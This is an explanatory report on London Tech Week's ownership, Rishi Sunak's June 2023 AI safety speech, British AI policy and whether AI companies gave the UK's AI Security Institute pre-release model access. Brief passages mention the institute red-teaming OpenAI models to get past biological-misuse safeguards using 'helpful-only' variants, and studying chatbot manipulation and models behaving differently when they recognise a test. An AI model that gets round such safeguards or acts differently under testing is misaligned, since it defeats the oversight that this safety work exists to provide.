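# London Tech Week, Founders Forum Group and Rishi Sunak's June 2023 speech on AI safety

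## What is London Tech Week, and who founded and runs it?

London Tech Week is a technology festival held every June, with a main exhibition and conference on one site and dozens of smaller events around the city. It is a trade event where start-ups look for investors and large firms look for customers. It is part of the history of AI safety policy because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened it on 12 June 2023 with a speech that made the case for Britain to lead on AI safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Three terms recur in discussion of that pledge. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its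 safeguards hold. Pre-deployment access means letting an outside body test a model before its developer releases it to the public, which Sunak's phrase does not strictly require.

### Who founded it

Published accounts disagree about who founded London Tech Week and when. In a November 2019 announcement for Founders Forum, the London network for technology founders that now helps to run the festival, Kai (2019) dated the festival's "inception" to 2012. The announcement, *Founders Forum partners with Informa Tech*, named Informa Tech Founders (a joint venture company) and London & Partners (the mayor's promotional agency) as owners, and Tech London Advocates, a coalition of people in the technology sector, as co-founder. It described Founders Forum only as a new partner. According to Lingua Sinica's reference entry *London Tech Week*, however, Founders Forum LLP co-founded the festival with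 Informa Festivals in 2014.

In June 2013 the events company UBM Live announced a partnership with London & Partners to create an annual "London Technology Week", beginning in the week of 16 June 2014. According to Advanced Television's *First London Technology Week announced for the Capital* (2013), the exhibition centre ExCeL London had brought the two together, and the head of London & Partners described UBM as the festival's creator. That December the organisers announced Tech London Advocates as their first founding partner (*Tech London Advocates Announced as Founding Partner for London Technology Week 2014*, PR Newswire, 2013).

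The Mayor of London's *Mayor outlines vision to make London the tech capital of the world* (2014), published in March, referred to the city's upcoming "inaugural Technology Week" in June. The launch release, which PR Newswire (2014) carried on the opening day, described the event as the "first ever" and credited UBM Live as organiser, in association with London & Partners, ExCeL London and Tech London Advocates. It did not credit Founders Forum, whose co-founder Brent Hoberman was a keynote speaker but was listed under a different business, the investment firm PROfounders Capital. The Mayor of London's *London cements position as tech capital of Europe* (2015) again credited UBM and the same three associates.

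The evidence therefore indicates that UBM Live and London & Partners founded London Tech Week, announcing it in 2013 and launching it in 2014, with Tech London Advocates as founding partner. Kai's date of 2012 cannot be right, because Kai names Tech London Advocates as a co-founder, and Russ Shaw only set up that group in 2013. There is no sign of Founders Forum among the organisers before 2019.

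It is less clear how Founders Forum came to be credited as a co-founder, but the festival's partners have used such titles loosely before. In August 2016 London & Partners took on KNect365, a division of the British events and publishing company Informa, as a new partner for the following year's festival. Informa's announcement, *London Tech Week aims to become leading global festival of technology* (2016), gave 2014 as the launch year and presented KNect365 as a newcomer. Seven months later, London & Partners' *Leading tech figures announced for flagship London Tech Week 2017 speaker programme* (2017) listed KNect365 among the festival's "founding partners". Founders Forum may have acquired its title in much the same way. London & Partners has a better claim to being a co-founder. Its promotional text in PCMA's *TECH EVENTS* credits the agency with co-founding the festival in 2014, and the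 2013 announcement supports this.

### The 2019 deal and the present owners

Founders Forum became involved in London Tech Week in November 2019, when Informa bought a minority stake in it and the two companies set up a joint venture to expand the event. City AM's *Publishing and events firm Informa buys stake in Founders Forum* (2019) reported the deal but gave no figure for the stake. The deal was a small addition to Informa's technology division, which was worth £300 million, and Informa's *Full Year 2019 Results Statement* mentions the venture only in passing.

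The deal combined Informa's ability to run large events, and its several years' experience of running this one, with what Kai called Founders Forum's "convening power", its ability to attract founders, chief executives and senior investors who might not otherwise attend a trade show. Two Founders Forum programmes, accelerateHER (for women in technology) and Founders of the Future (for young entrepreneurs), became part of the festival and in return got Informa's operational help in expanding abroad. *Informa boosts Tech Week*, in the trade newsletter Flashes & Flames, also described the deal as Informa's way of enlarging the festival.

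The venture was incorporated on 7 November 2019 as Tech Founders Limited, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for INFORMA TECH FOUNDERS LIMITED*. British companies must register anyone with significant control, which usually means more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Founders Forum LLP went on that register the day the company was incorporated and an Informa company the next day, according to the filings compiled in Menna's *INFORMA TECH FOUNDERS LIMITED*. On 1 July 2024 another Informa company, Informa Connect Holdings, replaced both. Endole's *Informa Tech Founders Limited*, which draws on the same register, lists a single shareholder and a single controller in late 2025, and 15 employees and a turnover of £5.05 million in 2024.

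Informa alone now formally owns the joint venture, but it still works with Founders Forum on the festival. Founders Forum says it is producing the 2026 festival "in partnership with Informa Festivals and London and Partners", and Microsoft (2025) called the group a "co-organiser" the year before. However, the venue's 2026 listing, Olympia's *Where global tech meets innovation*, names only Informa as organiser.

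A copyright notice in London Tech Week's *ClimateTech* (2023) named Informa Telecoms & Media and London & Partners as the owners of the event's name and logos, so Founders Forum did not own the brand even while it was a registered controller of the joint venture. Lingua Sinica now attributes the brand to Informa alone. It is uncertain whether London & Partners has given up its share since 2023.

Carolyn Dawson connects the two businesses more than anyone else. She began at Informa as a research analyst and conference producer, according to City AM's *Carolyn Dawson*, and was managing director of Informa Tech when it made the 2019 deal. She joined the board of the joint venture the day after it was incorporated. She later became president of Informa Tech and oversaw the venture, then moved to Founders Forum Group as chief executive. London Tech Week's *Carolyn Dawson* gives no date for the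 move, but she was in the post by June 2023, when Sunak spoke. She has an OBE for services to the festival and, as of late 2025, was still a director of the Informa company that she had overseen before the move.

Informa in turn has a seat on the group's board, held by Matthieu Comard, managing director of Informa Festivals. He also became a director of Informa Tech Founders in June 2025. Because Dawson and Comard each have roles on both sides, the order in which a press release names the two firms makes little practical difference to the festival.

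### Founders Forum Group

According to Founders Forum's *Our Story*, the group grew out of a 2005 gathering of 50 people in London, held so that European founders could talk with investors, chief executives and government leaders. City AM gives the starting year as 2011 and Flashes & Flames gives 2006, but the group's own date is consistent with its claim in 2019 to be in its fifteenth year. Hoberman, who had earlier co-founded the travel site lastminute.com, started the group with Henry Lane Fox and the banker Jonathan Goodwin. It has since held more than 40 forums in over 20 cities, and they remain invitation-only.

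The founders also built businesses that sell to, or invest in, the people who attend their forums. Founders Forum Group lists a recruitment firm, a law firm, the start-up builder Founders Factory and the venture fund firstminute capital, as well as the charity Founders Pledge. Hoberman has the kind of connections that such an events business depends on. He has advised four prime ministers and sits on an advisory board of Google Cloud, a sister business of Google DeepMind.

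In April 2023, two months before Sunak's speech, the group also bought Tech Nation, a support body for British start-ups. Tech Nation had lost a key government grant and announced in January that it would close. It shut on 31 March, before the sale, according to ITPro's *Some Tech Nation programs could continue after Founders Forum acquisition*. Tech Nation invited bids and chose the group for its "existing impact in the UK tech ecosystem", as quoted in Alternative Credit Investor's *Founders Forum acquires Tech Nation* (2023). The purchase put a private company in charge of programmes that had depended on public money, and the group promised to relaunch a number of them.

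The group's most visible AI activity outside the festival is the London AI Hub, a base for AI start-ups. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, set out the government's plans there on 10 February 2026, and thanked "Carolyn" and the teams of Tech Nation, London AI Founders and Merantix for creating the hub within a year. His speech, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (Narayan, 2026), was mostly about investment, skills and British ownership of technology. He mentioned safety research chiefly as a source of free software, citing the tools for evaluating models that the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published and that other governments and companies use. This suited the audience, since the group's business is helping founders to start and sell companies, and nothing in its own description of its work suggests a programme of AI safety research.

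### How many people attend

The organisers' attendance figures are hard to compare. After the first festival, they estimated close to 40,000 attendees across more than 200 independently run events, according to Business Travel Destinations (2014). For 2019, they claimed 58,000 attendees from more than 95 countries at over 300 events.

Three attendance figures circulated for 2023. Before the festival, Just Entrepreneurs' *London Tech Week returns to celebrate a decade uniting the UK tech* (2023) forecast over 10,000 people at the main site, the Queen Elizabeth II Centre in Westminster, and "many thousands more" elsewhere. Dawson gave a figure of 17,000 in the government's press release for the opening day, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023). Startups Magazine's preview, *Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Mayor of London Sadiq Khan to open*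 (2023), gave over 30,000 delegates from 148 countries, and UKTN's *London Tech Week 2023* (2023) repeated the 30,000 after the event. The most likely explanation is that some counts cover the main site and others the whole city. Even so, Dawson's description of the 2023 festival as the largest in its history is hard to reconcile with the figure of 58,000 for 2019.

The attendance figure usually given for 2026 is again more than 30,000. Shaw, writing as a founding partner, put the number of countries at more than 128 in *London Tech Week day five* (Shaw, 2026), while Stan put it at over 130 in *London Tech Week 2026* (Stan, 2026).

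Shaw and Stan also disagree about which edition the 2026 festival was. Shaw called it the 13th and Stan the 12th. The government and the organisers both celebrated 2023 as the tenth, which is correct for an annual event that began in 2014. The festival has not missed a year since, so 2026 was the 13th. Stan's number may come from subtracting 2014 from 2026.

### What the organisers control

Informa and Founders Forum Group choose the speakers, set the themes, sell the sponsorships and invite the guests. Their 2023 programme included a public conversation between Sunak and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the same event where Sunak announced the company's pledge. Dawson often greets the politicians. *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026) opens by thanking "Carolyn".

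The organisers do not control what ministers announce at London Tech Week. They advertise it to sponsors as a place where "policies are announced", but 2023 publicity carried by Just Entrepreneurs described it more exactly as a festival "often chosen by Government as a platform". The government decides whether to use the event, and the £100 million that Sunak put behind a new AI taskforce was government money. Access to the models was for the three companies to give.

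No evidence has been found that the organisers shaped the 2023 speech, and Sunak did not mention them in it. Their own public statements that week suggest other interests. The festival's three official themes were sustainability, the growth of British technology firms and digital transformation. In the government's press release, Dawson named deeptech, fintech, sustainability and life sciences as industries in which Britain could excel, but did not mention AI safety or access to models. Private influence remains possible, because a conversation between Downing Street and people as well connected as Hoberman would leave little public trace.

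## What did Sunak announce in June 2023, and did Britain become the home of AI safety regulation?

### The eleven weeks before the speech

Eleven weeks before Sunak spoke, his government proposed to manage AI without any new law. It published the proposal on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) contained five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, would apply the principles in their own sectors. The principles would have no legal force at first. The department expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard"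 to them later, unless the scheme worked without one.

The department argued that early legislation would burden businesses, and that the danger of an AI system depends on how people use it. A chatbot that summarises an article poses a different risk from one that gives medical advice. Regulating AI by its use is sensible for hospitals or banks, but less helpful for frontier models, which have uses in every sector. The white paper did not create a regulator for the companies that build these models.

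On 24 April the government committed £100 million to the Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) and public service procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. The first pilots in public services would start within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but most of the announcement was about growth and better services.

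Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street on 24 May. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives also agreed to work closely with the Taskforce on AI capability and public services, but the statement did not mention access to models. Sunak later recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised "even them", in an interview for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

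At the end of May, scientists and technology executives, including Altman, published a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The government cited this warning on 7 June, when Sunak, in Washington to meet President Biden, announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* promised a meeting of countries, companies and researchers to "agree safety measures" for the most significant risks. NCC Group's *News reaction* (2023) noted that Sunak was already pitching Britain as the world's hub for AI regulation on that trip, and that he faced the question of whether the country was too small for the role.

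### What was new in the speech

Most of the speech on 12 June was a pitch to founders and investors. Sunak covered taxes, visas and stock market rules, and announced the launch of HSBC Innovation Banking, which HSBC had built around the British arm of the failed Silicon Valley Bank.

Sunak turned to AI safety later, with a three-part plan. First, Britain would do safety research, using the £100 million for the Taskforce and access to the companies' models. Second, it would seek international cooperation between governments and laboratories, starting with the summit, which Sunak compared to COP, the annual United Nations climate talks. Third, it would use AI in public services, for instance to save teachers time on lesson planning and diagnose NHS patients faster. Sunak called the plan a "strategy for safe AI", although the public services part had little to do with safety.

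The access pledge was the only new AI measure in the plan. The £100 million dated from April and the £900 million for compute from the March Budget, and Sunak described the £2.5 billion for quantum technology as money the government was already investing. The summit had been announced five days earlier, although The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that Sunak "revealed" it in the speech. Computer Weekly's *Rishi Sunak calls for urgency in building out UK tech* correctly treated it as an earlier announcement.

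The description of the Taskforce did change. Sunak now presented its £100 million as proof that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". The next day, Hayward (2023) wrote in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* that the original announcement had emphasised building AI models to spur economic growth. That is broadly right, although Donelan's comments in April show that safety was part of the plan from the start.

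The government's press release that morning, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*, omits the pledge but includes the line about making Britain the home of AI safety regulation. There is no public explanation for the omission. The companies may have agreed late, or Downing Street may have wanted to hold some news back for the speech.

Sunak did not say how the access would work or exactly who would get it. The Next Web took the recipient to be the government, while Tech Monitor wrote of "UK researchers" and expected some of the work to go to universities. Tech Monitor asked all three companies how the arrangement would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying merely that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating.

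### Had the policy changed?

In his most quoted line, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be both the "intellectual home" and the "geographical home" of efforts to regulate AI safety worldwide. This was an odd ambition for a government that had just decided against an AI law, though not strictly a contradictory one, since a country can host an international body without having tough rules of its own. Sunak may have had this in mind. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted reports that Britain wanted to host a global AI watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But in the speech, Sunak proposed neither a watchdog nor any rules for one to enforce.

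Lawyers who commented that month disagreed about how much had changed. Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) interpreted the speech as part of a move away from "an innovation-first approach, in favour of greater regulation". Taylor Wessing wrote only that the government's tone appeared to be changing. Haynes Boone's *What direction for the UK regulation of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) still described the approach as "light touch" and its future as open. Hayward, a political journalist, wrote that Sunak was now more willing to acknowledge the dangers of AI but had not proposed any new regulation.

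Sunak's remarks that day, which followed the white paper's policy, support Hayward. Tech Monitor reported that in his conversation with Hassabis at the festival, he defended a "principles first" approach and spoke of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision.

On 28 November 2023, Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee, asked Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, to acknowledge a shift in emphasis towards safety since the white paper (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He did so, saying that the white paper's tone, though not its substance, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said ministers had naturally talked more about safety since then because so much work had gone into the Taskforce and the summit. He also called the choice between safety and innovation a false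 one, because people will not adopt AI that they cannot trust.

Camrose's account fits what the government did next. In February 2024 it reaffirmed its original approach in its response to the white paper consultation, as Freshfields' *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) reported. Sunak had moved money and attention towards the most extreme risks but left the law unchanged. He did not introduce Stephenson Harwood's "greater regulation" while he was in office.

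### Objections at the time

One worry was that the government was getting too close to the companies. The Next Web argued that, without a legal framework in place, the companies could influence how Britain approached the safety of their own products. It also gave a good argument for working with them, which was that it could help Britain evaluate their systems before legislation forced them to be more open elsewhere in Europe.

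Stowell raised the same worry with Camrose, asking how he would avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. He replied that new companies must be able to enter the market, and that large firms had dominated the summit's guest list only because they were closest to producing frontier models. His answer addressed competition, but not the possibility that officials who depend on a company's goodwill for access will be slow to criticise it. The government did deal with one personal conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, the investor it chose to chair the Taskforce, had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

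Sunak's later jobs have revived the objection. In October 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, and he took a similar post at Microsoft, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which at the time vetted former ministers' jobs. He told the committee that he would give his Anthropic pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the Anthropic job, and concluded that no one could reasonably see the job as a reward. It barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office. The Cabinet Office told the committee that Anthropic's agreements with the government were made after he left office. It apparently did not count the June 2023 pledge, perhaps because the pledge was informal.

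Other critics thought Sunak was focusing on the wrong risks. The same day as the speech, the trade union Prospect complained in *Sunak tech speech was a missed opportunity* (2023) that he had ignored the effect of AI on jobs, and cited its own poll, in which 60% of people wanted proper regulation of AI at work. This is a fair criticism of the speech, but Sunak did talk about jobs and lifelong education in his conversation with Hassabis. In October, speakers at a Royal Society event made the broader criticism that the emphasis on existential risk was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, according to Computer Weekly.

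Sunak replied the day after that event. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that a new AI Safety Institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Officials who appeared with Camrose a month later added that the institute would test for societal harms such as manipulation, and that a separate team in the department was tracking AI risks of every kind. They could not tell the committee that team's budget, whereas Camrose put the institute's at £400 million over the rest of the decade. The plan covered present harms, but it is hard to believe that they had equal priority.

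The Labour opposition criticised the lack of binding rules and called the white paper's approach "already outdated" at London Tech Week, according to the consultancy BCW. TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* contrasted Sunak's ambitions with the European Union's AI Act, which would require high-risk systems to pass an assessment before going on the market.

Camrose told the Lords that the government had no "philosophical objection" to legislation, but that no country yet had enough evidence to write good rules for frontier AI. He said voluntary testing could begin at once and would supply some of that evidence. He expected binding requirements to come "inevitably" at some point, but gave no date. The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a company refused to act on the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that if the company had broken no existing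 rule, its refusal would be evidence of the need to regulate, which meant it would face no penalty. Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that Labour, after winning the July 2024 election, dropped a planned AI bill from its first legislative programme at the last minute.

### From the Taskforce to AISI

The 2023 announcements gave Britain a testing laboratory but not a regulator. The Taskforce had begun as a body for building and adopting AI. Sunak appointed Hogarth to lead it in the run-up to the summit, and on 7 September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. In November it became AISI. The Star reported that Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley summit, but he had announced it a week earlier, in his speech of 26 October.

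Camrose gave AISI three purposes: to evaluate frontier models, to carry out and support basic research on AI safety, and to exchange information with other countries. He put its budget at about £65 million a year. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff. The Star described it as larger and better funded than its American counterpart, which was due to receive about $10 million that year.

Unlike a regulator, AISI has no power to demand information, set conditions or punish companies that break them. Its researchers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as explaining how to make a biological weapon, and report what they find to the developer, which decides what to change. They do not learn how the companies trained the models. In Camrose's scheme, the existing regulators had the "teeth", each within its own sector, and AISI had no legal means of making companies keep their side of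 the arrangement.

In June 2023 two critics, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague, called for something more ambitious, a national AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. It would in time become the "brain" for both a British and an international regulator. AISI somewhat resembles this laboratory, but the regulators that the laboratory was meant to serve do not exist.

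### Bletchley and the later summits

The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main product was the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and the European Union all signed. Getting China and the United States to sign the same text was a diplomatic success, given the national rivalry over AI. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts 29 signatories and describes the text as a political commitment. The signatories agreed to work together to identify the risks that concerned them all and to build a shared scientific understanding of them.

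The declaration was a political commitment, so it did not legally require any government to pass a law or stop a dangerous project, and the AI companies were not parties to it. Sunak's comparison with COP fails here because the climate talks rest on a treaty that places obligations on the countries taking part, even if they sometimes honour them weakly. COP also moves to a different host each year, so it was not a good model for giving regulation a permanent home.

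The AI summits also soon moved abroad. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea jointly announced that 16 companies had committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. At the 2025 Paris summit, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI. In the same month, the British government changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security". Rachovitsa sees both decisions as a sharp turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities, and says that AISI now deals only with security risks. That last claim goes too far, because The Star found the institute still studying how chatbots manipulate people and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

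Britain's influence has been greatest on the science. It proposed the international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and provided operational support for it. Rachovitsa counts seven countries that set up their own institutes in the two years after Britain set up AISI, and Britain has co-led some of the tests that these institutes run together. Sunak's phrase "intellectual home" is therefore a defensible description of part of what happened.

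Binding rules came from elsewhere. The European Union passed its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights body of 46 countries, drew up the first international treaty on AI. Rachovitsa credits Britain with helping to build agreement on that treaty. But in the month of Sunak's speech, Taylor Wessing noted reports that the United States, backed by Britain and Canada, was trying to weaken it so that it would cover private companies only in countries that chose to include them. If those reports were accurate, Britain was helping to weaken the only binding agreement on AI then under negotiation while offering to be the home of global AI regulation.

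### The plan for the G20

In September 2026 a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, revived the ambition. In his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he said he would put AI at the heart of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and press for "a single set of global principles and standards" on transparency and safety. He also wanted the standards to cover access to powerful models, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). His precedent was the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then implemented them at home.

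This is a better model than COP for what Sunak seemed to want, because each country would turn the principles into its own rules. It is still only a plan, and the G20 cannot impose anything on an unwilling member. Hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and most leading frontier developers are American.

Burnham's government has not settled on rules for Britain either. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan, still the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted a lawyer who thought this was an overstatement, because no law forbids training frontier models as such, though a developer that trains one on unlicensed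 material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners.

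## Did Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic give the access they promised?

### What they promised

The only public wording of the June 2023 pledge, "early or priority access", is Sunak's. None of the companies appears to have published its own version at the time, so there are no agreed terms to check their actions against.

A company could meet the promise of "early or priority access" by giving either one. "Early" most naturally means before the public gets the model, although a company might also use the word for access a few days after launch. "Priority" is looser and could mean a place ahead of other researchers in the queue for a model already on sale. In *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, Morrison called the offer simply "early access", which made it sound firmer than it was.

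Sunak also did not say how much access the companies would give. With the least access, testers use the same product as any customer. With more, they use a version without its safeguards, which shows what the model can do when it does not refuse requests. With still more, they get internal information from the company, such as how its safety monitoring works. Sunak did not specify whether the pledge covered every new model or only the most powerful, how long testers would have, or what would happen if a company refused access.

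At the end of the Bletchley summit, on 2 November 2023, Sunak announced a separate agreement on testing. A group of governments and leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that governments should help test new frontier models before and after release. This agreement was clearer about timing than the June pledge, but it was also voluntary.

A company could keep one of these promises and break the other. If it gave AISI a model a week after launch, but before outside academics, it would provide priority access but not the pre-release testing agreed at Bletchley. If it let only the American government test a model before launch, it could claim to follow the Bletchley agreement, which several governments had joined, without giving Britain early access. A short pre-release test for a single danger might satisfy the Bletchley agreement without providing the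 research access that Sunak had described.

### The first year

On 17 April 2024, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, asked Michelle Donelan whether AISI had seen the more sophisticated models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed their models at AISI's request. Donelan replied that AISI was testing models before and after deployment, but said she could not name them because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries the exchange in *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). Later that month, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release access.

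*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which Clark's committee published on 28 May 2024, shortly before the general election, addressed the matter. As Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*, the committee said that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, which was meant to be a focus of AISI's work. It called on the next government to name any developer that had refused. The committee named none itself, and no government appears to have named any since. The criticism may not apply to all three companies, or to any of them, because other developers, such as Meta, had also joined the Bletchley agreement.

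Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

### What AISI has tested since

AISI said it had tested 16 models in its first year. By October 2025 the total was over 30, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These totals are weak evidence of whether the companies kept their pledge, because they combine tests before and after release, and AISI can test a public model without its developer's help. They also leave out any model that AISI requested but did not get.

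In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI extensive access before releasing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI repeatedly tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" variants, which answer requests that the public version would refuse, and the written reasoning of its safety monitor. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and in response OpenAI changed its products and how it enforces its rules and trains its filters. An ordinary customer could not have done this work, so the access was clearly worth having in this case.

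Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but took weeks to publish information about its safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments companies had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that AISI was among the outside bodies that had tested the model. However, Time magazine reported that AISI had received the model only after its release.

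If that is right, the model did not get the pre-release testing agreed at Bletchley, but Google may still have kept Sunak's pledge by giving "priority" access. Google had labelled the March version "experimental", but for safety purposes a public trial should count as a release, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can do so during the trial.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. When it launched the model in November 2025, it said AISI had received early access. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

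There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, since a company may be less willing to hand over an unreleased product if a minister will announce it. But the public therefore learns about most tests from the companies, which have more reason to publicise a pre-release test than to disclose that none took place.

Narayan said more on 8 July 2026, when he gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked whether this meant all of their models, he said he did not know about the first generation, but that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among the recent ones. This is the strongest official statement so far that all three companies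 were cooperating.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, thought the tests were less thorough than this suggested. He said AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a "compressed testing window". Narayan denied that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, said it got a first look "well before deployment", and offered to send the committee more detail.

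The two accounts are compatible. AISI may have received each model before release but had too little time to finish testing it, or it may have tested a version that the developer later changed. Either would count as early access, but AISI would know less about the product that the public used.

### September 2026

Two months after Narayan's evidence, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both described this as a first for the company. That claim is hard to check for the early models, because ministers would not say what AISI was testing in 2024. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as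 Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model, which suggested that the decision was the company's own. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

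Anthropic had reason to take the request seriously, because on 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, as the defence think tank RUSI describes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Taken literally, the order would have covered AISI's British staff, but there is no public account of whether it interrupted their work. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said only a set of American organisations had access to the model and that the company was working with the American government to widen access.

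It is less clear whether OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before launching them on 22 September, the same day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote that AISI would not get access to the new models and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But Stan reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and OpenAI declined to comment.

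On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan gave a speech on AI security at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

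The interruption lasted about a month. It showed that another government could tell the companies to wait, a risk few commentators had considered in 2023. They had worried more that the companies would break their promises or gain too much influence over the British government. Sunak had promised "priority" without saying over whom, and he could not guarantee that Britain would come before the United States.

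### Should the law require access?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. On 23 September 2026, while the White House request was in force, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

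Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the case for a law on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its MPs, from three parties, listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The second was the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praised AISI's work but said that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Other gaps included the lack of any power to halt a release and of any duty to report incidents. A right to test a model would achieve little if the government could do nothing about a bad result.

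Supporters of AISI have reached similar conclusions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, but say its way of working has been "under threat" because it relies on the companies' goodwill. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that people who think AISI makes regulation unnecessary misunderstand its role.

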